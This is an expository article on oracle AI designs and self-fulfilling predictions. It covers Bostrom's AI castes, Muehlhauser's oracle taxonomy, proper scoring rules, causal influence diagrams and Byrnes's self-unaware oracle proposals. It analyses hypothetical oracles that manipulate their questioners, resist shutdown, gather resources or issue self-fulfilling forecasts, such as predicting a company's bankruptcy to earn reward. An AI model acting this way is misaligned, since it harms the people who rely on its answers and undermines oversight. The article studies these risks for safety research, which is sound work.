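# Oracle AI Designs and the Self-Fulfilling Prediction Problem

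## What an oracle AI is and how its forecasts are scored

An oracle AI is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers. People ask it a question or request a forecast, then decide for themselves what to do with the answer. Researchers who study how to control very capable AI have discussed such systems for more than twenty years, reasoning that a system that only informs is safer than one that acts. People can check or ignore an answer, which they cannot do with an action the system has already taken.

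In computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve at all, an "oracle" is an imaginary black box that instantly answers a mathematical question, possibly one that no program could answer. An oracle AI, by contrast, is an ordinary computer system that can be wrong, and most of the hard questions about it concern the people who read its answers. A reader's comment on *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, objects to the reuse of the word.

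In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed the oracle among several "castes" of advanced AI, which are summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. A tool is not goal-directed. The boundaries between castes are loose. A pocket calculator already counts as a narrow oracle with superhuman ability, and a more general oracle might be either a tool or a goal-directed agent that its builders have confined to answering questions. The castes also do not differ much in what they could eventually bring about, since an oracle's owner can ask for a blueprint and build from it, although a person must first read the blueprint and choose to build.

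### The case for oracles and the early objections

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a page on a forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits Bostrom with the name. In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (2005) argued that it seemed easier to specify the goal of answering a question within simple limits than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would want it. His example was to find the most accurate answer obtainable in five seconds, using certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask for drugs to cure cancer, or for advice on how to develop more ambitious AI, before anybody launched one. Michael Wilson, to whom Bostrom was replying, had objected that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise the world through them. Bostrom accepted that somebody would have to limit the right to ask, but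 answered that an unwise asker without an oracle would presumably build something worse.

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued against the most common form of the proposal, which holds that an AI that only answers questions needs no goals. A person who looks at a watch and says "7:30" seems to need no goal, but only because the watch, the eyes and the habit of answering already exist. A machine that gives superhuman answers has to plan what to learn, sift what it has learned and choose one reply from an enormous number of possible ones. That is a powerful search for a narrow target, and powerful searches can have results that nobody intended. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a universe full of tiny users who ask tiny questions, because tiny questions are easy to answer.

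People who hear this objection tend to suggest a sealed box, or a rule that forbids the machine any effect except through its answers. Yudkowsky rejected both. A boxed machine can still affect the people who read its answers, who can be manipulated. The rule is impossible to follow because every computation moves electrons and so has some physical effect outside the machine. He argued that building a trustworthy oracle is a hard alignment problem in its own right, much like the one the proposal was meant to avoid, but he did not conclude that building an oracle is impossible.

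This argument makes a stronger case that search is needed than it does about what the search must aim for. A system might search hard for the most accurate answer without searching for the one with the most desirable consequences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on that difference. It describes earlier oracle research as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence, and proposes instead to train a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

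In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined possible safeguards at length and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives another reason to work on oracles. If libertarians, communists and various religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, the machines would differ because each group would have to build in its own values. But all of them would want an oracle that stayed confined and answered accurately.

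The safeguards in the companion paper include physical confinement, attempts to shape the machine's motivation, and audits of a random sample of its answers. Confinement can block an escape through hardware, but it does much less to limit influence through the answers. By the paper's own account, even an oracle restricted to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could push human development in a particular direction. Nobody can remove that influence without giving up the answers, which are the reason for having an oracle.

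### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is the cleanest setting for studying this influence. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the predictor, which only makes forecasts, among its kinds of oracle. Capable machine forecasters now exist. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. The margin had been about 20 points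 in the second quarter of 2025.

A probabilistic forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. One dry day does not prove that forecast wrong, so rewarding good forecasters requires a rule that scores each probability against the outcome. Forecasters can game a poorly designed rule. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather, and so might forecast something other than what they expected.

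Brier's remedy was to grade by squared error. Let p be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The loss is (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose that the event has probability 0.7 whatever anyone reports:

| Report | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
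| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The expected loss in the second row, for example, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no other report has a lower one. If the loss were the distance between p and y without the square, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would do best to claim certainty, because the expected loss would be 0.30 for a report of 1 and 0.42 for a report of 0.7.

A little algebra shows why squaring works. If the event has probability q, the expected loss from reporting p is

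q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for reporting something other than q, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second term measures the event's own uncertainty, and the forecaster cannot change it. It is largest for a coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain.

Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score. In the paper's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who always gave a 0.3 chance of rain would have scored 0.42, twice the 0.21 above, and one who always gave a 0.2 chance would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19.

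Squared error is a proper scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, in which a higher score is better. S(p, q) is the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when outcomes follow q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if S(q, q) is strictly larger whenever p differs from q. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers train large language models to predict text by minimising the negative of this score.

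Squared error has also become a training signal. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a system for training AI agents on live questions about real events, the reward is minus the squared error, and an answer that is not a valid probability earns −1, the worst possible grade. The agents' accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight consecutive days of training. The main experiments in *AlphaBet* (2026) also use the negative Brier score. A proper scoring rule therefore looks like a natural objective for an oracle, because it rewards accuracy and honest reporting earns the highest reward.

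### When people read the forecast

All of this assumes that q is fixed. The literature on scoring rules mostly leaves this assumption unstated, but Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found it stated in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which requires that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it.) The assumption is safe for forecasts of rain and for *AlphaBet*, which trains on questions that have already resolved.

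When people read a forecast about their own affairs, their response often changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues note that a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers along other roads, and a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead governments to impose distancing that keeps cases down. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to take out their money before the bank fails. The depositors read the forecast in the newspaper and use it to decide whether to withdraw.

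To describe such cases, let p now be the announced probability and f(p) the probability that the event has once people have heard the announcement. The function f is the reaction function. For rain it is flat: if the chance is 0.7, then f(p) = 0.7 whatever the forecaster announces. For the bank, Oesterheld and colleagues made up a curve that rises with p, because a gloomier forecast frightens more depositors:

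f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 0.3, the chance of a run becomes about 0.25. If it prints 0.8, the chance becomes about 0.82. If it prints 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the bracketed terms multiply to zero and the chance equals the printed forecast. Each of these three forecasts would be accurate once published, so the forecaster no longer has a single true probability to find.

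When more than one forecast would be accurate, somebody has to choose which one the oracle should give. Nearly everyone with money in the bank would prefer a forecast of 0.1 and a calm week to a forecast of 0.9 and a probable collapse, but requiring accuracy doesn't favor either forecast, because both are accurate. Libertarians and communists agree that a safe oracle should answer accurately, but they may disagree about which accurate answer it should give, because the choice affects who gains and who loses.

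The other question is which answer an oracle will give, and that depends on how its builders reward it. Under squared error, put f(p) in place of q in the formula for the expected loss:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The second term used to be fixed, but now it depends on the announcement, so a forecaster can lower its expected loss by making the event itself more predictable. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. The two extremes therefore score equally well, and better than the middle, even though the bank probably survives in one case and probably fails in the other. The formula also doesn't guarantee that one of the three accurate forecasts has the lowest expected loss. Readers would struggle to notice these problems, because Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f and the people asking do not. That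 assumption is plausible if the forecaster is much more capable than they are.

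## The kinds of oracle, by what they output and what they aim at

Muehlhauser's March 2012 taxonomy, which LessWrong traces to an old draft by Daniel Dewey, first divides oracles by whether they have a goal. A goal-seeking oracle, or "True Oracle AI", is an agent whose goal concerns answers. Informal versions of that goal include "answer all questions" and "have no other effect on the outside world". A goal-free oracle, or "Oracular non-AI", informs people, but neither it nor any of its internal parts pursues a goal. Muehlhauser compares it to a very smart calculator. It is called "non-AI" because the taxonomy reserves "AI" for goal-seeking systems, though one reader of the post objected that all the examples were plainly intelligent.

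Muehlhauser then divides the goal-free oracles by what they put out:

- An advisor takes a body of data about the real world and computes an answer to "what ought we to do?"
- A question-answerer takes the data together with a question, and computes the answer to that question.
- A predictor takes the data and gives a probability distribution over future data.

Suppose a health ministry faces an epidemic and gives each system the same hospital records and medical literature. An advisor might tell the ministry to close schools for three weeks and vaccinate care-home staff first. To reach that advice, it has to decide how much lost schooling is worth one life saved, even if nobody at the ministry has considered the question. A question-answerer responds only when asked. If an official asks how many hospital beds the country will need, it might answer 12,000 with schools open and 7,000 with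 schools closed. The ministry then decides whether the difference justifies the lost schooling. A predictor might give a 30% chance that next month's reports show more than 10,000 patients in hospital. That figure already accounts for what the ministry is likely to do, so officials can't learn from it what closing the schools would achieve.

### Whether a safe oracle needs the whole of human values

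Muehlhauser argues that most of these systems are either unsafe or "FAI-complete". FAI stands for Friendly AI, an older name for an AI whose goals fully fit human values. A problem is FAI-complete if anyone able to solve it could also build a Friendly AI. If a safe oracle is that hard to build, it saves its builders no work, and they might as well build the Friendly AI. For goal-seeking oracles the argument goes like this:

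1. A goal-seeking oracle is not cut off from the world. Questions and data go in, answers come out, and people act on the answers.
2. It chooses its answers to serve its goal, as any agent chooses its actions. Its channel to the world is narrower than a robot's, but the difference is one of degree.
3. A superintelligent system could have large effects even through a narrow channel.
4. If a goal of answering questions omits some detail of what people value, a terrible state of the world may satisfy it very well.
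5. The list of such details is practically endless, so no set of patches will cover them.
6. Only a goal that contains human values in full is therefore safe, and whoever can write that goal can build a Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser starts listing the patches an oracle would need, to show how long the list would be. The oracle must not seize resources to compute its answers, defend itself against shutdown, or threaten people. It must not trick the questioner into asking easy questions, build a substitute questioner who asks them, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

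The weak step in the argument is the inference that an endless list of prohibitions requires the whole of human values. Most of the prohibitions on Muehlhauser's list concern a few kinds of conduct, such as gathering resources or manipulating the person who asks. A designer who found a general way to rule those out wouldn't have to teach the machine what people think about justice or music. The argument holds only if no such general way exists, and the list doesn't establish that.

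Armstrong made a similar reply under the post. He agreed that an oracle with an unlimited channel and no limits on its motives would be extremely dangerous, but said nobody had shown that every combination of physical limits and limits on motives must fail. He also offered a deliberately silly counterexample to the claim that a confined oracle is as dangerous as a free AI. He imagined a machine that goes wild if it is outside its box, and otherwise stays inside and is friendly. Because this machine is safe only in its box, making a confined oracle safe is a different problem from making a free AI safe. This example is weaker than his point about the burden of proof, because the machine's instructions include "be friendly", which may require all the values that Muehlhauser says a designer must write down.

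Another reader thought that Muehlhauser had given a bad argument for the right policy. A channel of a few bits, with no information in the timing of the answer, might well contain a superintelligence. The better reasons for worry were practical. Nobody knows how narrow the channel must be, and operators who want more useful answers will be tempted to widen it or drop a precaution. These reasons apply even if an oracle can be safe with much less than full human values.

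Advisors have no goals, but before one can compute what people ought to do, somebody has to define "ought" in computable terms. According to Muehlhauser, that takes either a complete formal statement of human values or a formal method for finding them. The machine also needs a full theory of how to choose means to ends. Anybody who had both would have the main parts of a Friendly AI.

One reader suggested avoiding the problem by asking narrower questions, such as which of three options would best satisfy a stated measure of success. The ministry could ask which of three school policies would lead to the fewest deaths by June. Because the officials choose the measure, the machine doesn't have to weigh deaths against schooling. If they choose a poor measure, the answer will share its flaws. For example, the policy with the fewest deaths by June might lead to more deaths in July. The reader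 thought a clever sequence of such questions could achieve a lot fairly safely, but doubted that people could keep asking them indefinitely.

The demand for a formal statement of values also predates large language models, which learn a good deal from text about what people want. In *Fragility of value vs LLMs*, a forum debate, one participant suggests that a trained model could serve as the measure of value. Another objects that a machine can know what people value and pursue something else. That objection has force against a goal-seeking oracle. An advisor without goals only has to work out which actions fit a person's values, without adopting them, so a model's understanding would be more useful there. It still wouldn't be enough, because people's values conflict and a record of how people behave doesn't establish how they ought to behave.

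Muehlhauser poses a dilemma for question-answerers. If the system can correctly say what we ought to do, its builders have already solved the advisor problem. If it can't, many of its answers are "radically unsafe", because whether a course of action is safe depends on what people value.

One comment under the post disputes the second half of the dilemma. The commenter argues that a machine without goals has no reason to persuade anyone that its answer is safe, and that people already use tools that answer some of their questions and leave them to judge the risks. The commenter asked for an example of a disaster, and another reader proposed a cure for cancer that works by killing all cellular life. The reader admitted that nobody would fall for this, but said people might fall for a treatment that altered how they think.

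The commenter replied that governments require safety tests for new drugs. A hostile AI could design a treatment to pass the tests and do harm later. A question-answerer without goals would design such a treatment only by accident, about as often as a well-meaning but fallible human researcher. This reply is good where tests exist and catch errors before many people are exposed. It is weaker for the first technology of its kind, and weaker still if the machine produces designs much faster than people can test them.

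Another reader pointed out that the word "unsafe" covers two different dangers. An answer can be dangerous because of the knowledge it contains, as any new knowledge can be, or because the machine that gave it was pursuing a goal. A correct recipe for a pathogen is dangerous even if it comes from an encyclopaedia. A powerful question-answerer could make that kind of danger much worse, because a person who would never spend ten years becoming an expert in biological weapons might spend ten minutes asking. The remedies are limits on who may ask and what they may ask, which Bostrom and Wilson had already reached in their 2005 exchange. Those limits do little to protect against a machine that chooses its answers for their effects.

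Muehlhauser does not think predictors escape either, and argues separately that a very powerful one acquires a goal of its own.

### Where the kinds run together

Whether an oracle acts as an advisor, a question-answerer or a predictor depends heavily on how people use it. An official who asks a question-answerer "what should I do?" is using it as an advisor, which brings back the whole problem of specifying values. A question can also introduce someone else's goals. To answer "what would a ruthless dictator do?" well, a machine with no goals of its own has to work out what would serve the dictator's goals.

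A predictor can also supply designs or recommendations when people ask it to forecast something that depends on their response to the forecast. Suppose a manufacturer asks what it will be making in five years. An accurate, detailed answer would contain the designs, and engineers who read it could start work immediately. The manufacturer would have an answer to "what could we build?" without having asked that question. One of Muehlhauser's readers called such a predictor a "lobotomized Question-Answerer": people get answers from it, but they can't choose the questions, because the interaction between the forecast and its readers determines which questions get answered. In the epidemic example, a predictor that forecasts the ministry's Friday announcement is in effect recommending it, if the ministers trust the predictor and haven't made up their minds.

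An oracle answers questions, while some other systems offer information without being asked. Among Bostrom's castes, the oracle corresponds to the genie, since both wait for a request, but the sovereign, which acts without waiting for one, has no counterpart that only informs. Two further types fill that gap. An informer selects information and sends it to people unasked, as a phone does when it suggests wishing someone a happy birthday, or a video site does when it recommends the next film. A controller is an informer that has a suggestion for nearly every decision, and its suggestions are so good that a person who departs from them can expect to do worse. It might suggest which funds to buy on Tuesday and which jokes to make at a meeting. It has no power to decide anything, but a person who always follows its suggestions has effectively handed their decisions over to it.

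Turning an oracle into an informer takes almost no engineering. A short program could ask the oracle every minute, "What is the most important thing I could know now, and is it worth interrupting me?" Forecasting systems can also become informers if they start choosing which forecasts would be most valuable to make. How much people let machines decide what to tell them will depend mostly on how much more they trust the machine than themselves.

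These blurred borders matter for regulation. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), by the AI safety writer Steven Byrnes, argues for oracles partly on the grounds that outsiders could check a ban on everything else. Byrnes proposed the rule that an artificial general intelligence may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. An auditor has some chance of verifying that, but much less chance of verifying that an autonomous agent has only a small impact. A commenter replied that people who are formally in the loop may make little difference in practice. A controller is a good example, since it obeys the pixel rule completely. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

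### What the system earns its reward for

It is also useful to classify oracles by what earns them reward and whether their answers can affect that reward, because the type of output doesn't show why an oracle gives one answer rather than another. Two question-answering oracles could give the same answer, one because it was the most accurate available and the other because of what readers would do next.

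*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to determine this from a diagram. A causal influence diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward and a node for each other relevant factor. An arrow from A to B means that A affects B, except that an arrow into the decision shows what the system knows when it decides. For a question-answering system, the decision is the answer, and the reward depends on the question, the answer and the state of the world, because these determine whether the answer was right. If people read the answer, there is also an arrow from the answer to the state of the world.

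A system has what the paper calls an intervention incentive on some node X if it could earn more by controlling X as well as its own decision than by making the decision alone. In symbols:

max V(π, c) > max V(π).

Here π is the system's policy (its rule for choosing answers), c is a change in how X comes about, and V is the expected reward. The maximum on the left is over both π and c. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows still leads from X to the reward after the analyst deletes the arrows that bring useless information to the decision.

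Take a system that forecasts a share price. The price affects the reward, so the system has an intervention incentive on the price: if it could set the price, it would never be wrong. The same is true of rain, since a forecaster who controlled the clouds would have a perfect record. The difference is in what the answer can reach:

- Rain: answer → reward ← weather
- Shares: answer → price → reward, and also answer → reward

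The rain forecaster would gain from controlling the weather but cannot do so. The share forecaster can influence share prices, because investors read its forecast and trade on it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week, after which investors lose confidence and the company fails.

The reward can favour this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the company has a 5% chance of failing if the system answers "no". That answer earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average. If answering "yes" would cause a panic that raises the chance of failure to 98%, that answer earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the system does better by ruining a healthy company. If nobody read the answer, "yes" would earn 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90.

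A later paper, *Agent Incentives* (2021), combines incentive and means in one criterion. A system can have an "instrumental control incentive" on X if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The share diagram has such a chain, but the rain diagram does not. For any diagram with such a chain, the proof constructs one case in which each node on the chain copies the node before it, so that the decision sets the reward. The diagram therefore shows only where an incentive could exist, and whether it does exist depends on the actual numbers. If investors ignore the oracle, for example, its answer has no effect on the price despite the arrow between them, and the reaction function is as flat as it is for rain.

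An agent can have an incentive to control something without acting for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes what the best possible policies would benefit from controlling from a particular agent's reasons for choosing its policy. A poorly trained share-price forecaster, for example, might never learn that it can move prices. The diagrams are most informative about systems that are very good at getting reward, which are also the kind Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had in mind.

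*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of diagram for several ways of training a question-answering system. In ordinary supervised learning, a person labels the training examples independently of the system's answers, for example by saying what a photograph shows, so the answers cannot change the labels. Proving theorems has the same structure, because a program can check a proof. So does one version of iterated distillation and amplification. In that version, a person breaks hard questions into simpler ones, puts those to weaker systems, and assembles the answers into a label for training a stronger system.

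Developers often stop training a system before they release it, and after that it earns no reward. Everitt and colleagues treat the reward after release as a useful fiction, because the system goes on acting as if it were still being rewarded as it was in training. A forecaster that learned only from labels it couldn't affect will go on answering as if it couldn't affect events, even after it has millions of readers. Its forecasts may then be wrong because they leave out how readers respond, but its training never favoured the ruinous "yes". If its owner resumes training on prices recorded after investors have read its forecasts, its answers can again affect the prices it is trained on.

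In debate, two systems argue for rival answers and a person decides which one wins. The reward depends on the judge's decision, so nobody has to wait for events to assign it. This is useful for questions such as which climate policy will leave a healthy planet in a hundred years. The systems also have no need to make their answers come true. They do have an incentive to influence the judge, and the method relies on each system exposing the other's tricks. Everitt and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct.

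### An oracle that takes no account of its own effects

Instead of adjusting the reward, a builder might try to make an oracle that doesn't model the effects of its own answers. It would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and print its best guess. Such an oracle couldn't deliberately deceive or manipulate people, because that requires predicting how they will react. Byrnes speculated about how to build one in a series of posts, though he considers this still an open problem.

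*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), his first attempt, describes a system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". It might read news stories about a famous oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico and never conclude that they were about itself. To get a cure for cancer, people would ask it for the most likely course of events in which somebody finds a cure within ten years. A commenter objected that a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training might well produce the self-knowledge that the design forbids. The commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe from this kind of trouble, but thought that nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether they had succeeded.

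Within weeks, Byrnes dropped the requirement that the system not know what it is. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) restricts the system's training and use instead. Developers hide parts of existing files, such as the next word of a text, and train the system to fill them in. They fix the files and their order before training begins, and freeze the system when it ends. After that, the system only answers questions, and people ask it only about worlds where nobody has built an artificial general intelligence, for instance how someone there would probably improve the solar cell.

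Most of the protection against self-fulfilling predictions comes from training on files that were written beforehand. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes calls this kind of training "postdiction", since the system guesses at something that already exists. Someone probably wrote the next word of a text years earlier, so the system's guess can't change it.

The protection is easy to lose by accident. Byrnes imagines people who watch a system's predictions of share prices while it is still learning. When it predicts a rise, they buy, and the price rises. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against companies. Its predictions of rises therefore come true more often than its predictions of falls, and training gradually teaches it to stop predicting falls. Nobody rewarded it for moving the market, and it may not model the people watching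 it. *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019) describes people who ask a system for a promising solar-cell material and then, trying to be helpful, train it on articles about the material it named, so that its answers determine what it has to predict next.

Removing the reward for influence also doesn't guarantee that a system will never seek it. In the 2021 post, Byrnes hoped that no step of the computation would happen because of its expected effects through the outside world. A commenter answered that training might still produce a system with aims of its own, if that were a simpler solution to the training task. Byrnes thought this unlikely, because planning in the real world doesn't help to fill in hidden words and would only add complexity. The commenter suspected that a system good enough at modelling the world and searching over strategies would gain the ability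 to plan with little added complexity. Neither had evidence to settle the question, and Byrnes described his own view as a hunch. He had also lost much of his interest in the proposal because he had come to think that prediction alone would not produce general intelligence.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition could help to tell whether a builder had succeeded. An oracle of the kind Byrnes wanted would not count as an agent, because it would give the same answer whether or not the ministry published it. A bank-run forecaster that allows for its readers would count as one, because it would change its forecast if depositors became calmer. It would count even if it had no preference between a run and no run. The definition therefore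 counts as agents some systems that Muehlhauser might have classed as calculators.

The bank example also shows what an oracle loses by ignoring its effects. A commenter on Byrnes's work gave the example "You aren't going to think about ice cream", a prediction that is false as soon as anyone reads it. The commenter suggested that the most useful system would make predictions that stay true after people hear them. A system can hardly do that without modelling its readers. An oracle that ignores its effects can also give harmful answers. Byrnes considered a case in which the system describes a cure for cancer but leaves out, as an irrelevant detail, that the treatment starts a plague. He didn't find this very worrying because people could ask follow-up questions and trust the answers to be free of manipulation, although they would still have to think of the right questions.

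The table below classifies oracles by type of output and source of reward, again using the epidemic as the example. Two designs avoid the middle column in other ways. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose gains nothing from the effects of its predictions.

| | Reward depends on an answer that already exists | Reward depends on what happens after people read the answer | Reward depends on readers' judgement |
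|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Learns to repeat what experts recommended in past epidemics, including their mistakes | Gains from any advice that improves the official measure, such as testing fewer people so that recorded cases fall | Gains from advice that ministers like |
| Question-answerer | Learns to match known facts about past outbreaks | Gains from an answer that makes itself true | Gains from a persuasive answer, right or wrong |
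| Predictor | Learns to fill in old case records, and may be wrong once people react to its forecasts | Gains from a forecast that makes case numbers easier to predict | Gains from a forecast that sounds plausible |

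## Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Forecasters have to allow for readers' reactions, even if they don't care what happens. Suppose an agricultural economist expects a glut of wheat and publishes a forecast of falling prices. Farmers who believe the forecast plant something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes this example from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roger Buck. The forecast fails because people trusted it, even if the economist reasoned perfectly from the data. An honest expert, a self-interested one and an AI system all face this problem, because it comes from how people react to the forecast, not from the forecaster's motives.

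### Self-fulfilling, influential, or right anyway

To find out what a forecast did, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose the chance of a run on the bank is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing, and that depositors react to a printed forecast as in the curve from Oesterheld and colleagues:

| Forecast printed | Chance of a run afterwards | Effect of the forecast |
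|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | Self-defeating: it would have been right if nobody had read it |
| 0.4 | 0.355 | Influential, but wrong |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | Self-fulfilling |

A forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain belongs in none of these rows, because it would have been just as accurate if nobody had published it. The equation f(p) = p holds for both the rain forecast and the bank forecast of 0.9, so we can't use it to tell whether a forecast caused what it predicted. Writers on the subject often call any fixed point self-fulfilling. In the stricter sense, p must also differ from the chance the event would have had without the forecast.

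The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and used it in the stricter sense. According to Biggs (2011) in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Merton meant a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. One of his examples was a bank run in 1932.

According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a prediction can fulfil itself only if somebody treats it as credible and uses it, and the thing predicted is sensitive to that use. This sensitivity can take two forms. A teacher who hears that a pupil will do well may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more. Or the teacher may change only the marking, and grade the pupil's essay generously because it was expected to be good. The prediction of a high mark comes true in both cases, but the pupil learns more only in the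 first. A forecasting system that trains on recorded marks can't distinguish the two cases.

Harel counts a prediction as self-fulfilling only if people come to believe it and act on that belief. This excludes the case of a scholar who predicts how many articles will appear in a certain group of journals, and whose own article announcing the prediction brings the total to exactly that number. Publication made the prediction true without any reader reacting to it. Predictions that people believe and act on are also the ones that matter for an oracle.

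A self-fulfilling forecast is hard to detect because nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't been published. If a newspaper reports a 0.9 probability that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails, the forecaster appears accurate even if the report caused the failure.

### The case against public forecasts, and the reply

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his reasoning in their survey *Performative Prediction*, a forecast with authority and a wide audience causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern thought this set all forecasts of social events apart from forecasts of natural ones.

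In 1935 Morgenstern turned to theories that assume everyone foresees the future perfectly. Each person would then have to understand all the connections in the economy, and so master economic theory. In the passages translated in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), he calls this a paradox because what economics is supposed to study already presupposes economics.

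The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the man in Greek myth whose parents helped bring about a prophecy by trying to escape it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he gave the example of a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believe it sell on the third day, prices fall a day early, and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster instead predicts a fall on the third day, investors sell on the second.

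These arguments show that a forecast will often go wrong if its author ignores how readers will react, but not that every possible forecast will. Perhaps some number remains correct after everyone has reacted to it, and a clever forecaster could announce that number.

Two papers from 1954 concluded that a correct public prediction exists even when people react to it, as long as their reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the people involved never hear, and studied forecasts of a market price. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can produce a bandwagon effect, where voters join the likely winner, or an underdog effect, where they rally to the likely loser.

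The proof for a single probability starts with g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the event's chance exceeds the forecast.

1. If the forecast is 0, then g(0) = f(0), which is a probability and so is at least 0.
2. If the forecast is 1, then g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no probability exceeds 1.
3. If f is continuous, g is too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere along the way.
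4. Where g(p) = 0, f(p) = p, so the forecast p is correct once published.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same proof as a drawing exercise. Anyone who draws a line from the left side of a square to the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal.

An election shows what the forecaster gains. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a race in which a near-certain forecast makes the result less certain, because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If the favourite would have a 0.9 chance of winning with no published forecast, the model gives

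f(p) = 0.9 − 1.6(p − 0.5)².

If a forecaster publishes 0.9, the forecast will be wrong, because the chance drops to about 0.64. The forecaster can avoid this by solving f(p) = p and publishing the solution, 0.78, because the chance will then be 0.78. This removes the need for the endless revisions in Popper's example, where the forecaster keeps adjusting to voters' reactions.

The pencil argument works for one number. A forecast for three candidates consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible forecasts fill a triangle, which has no diagonal to cross. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers this case. In any finite number of dimensions, a continuous map from a closed, bounded shape with no holes or dents into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The 1954 result therefore holds for any finite number of outcomes, and for a list of prices if they stay within fixed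 limits. Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find the point, but with one probability and a known f, a forecaster can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval.

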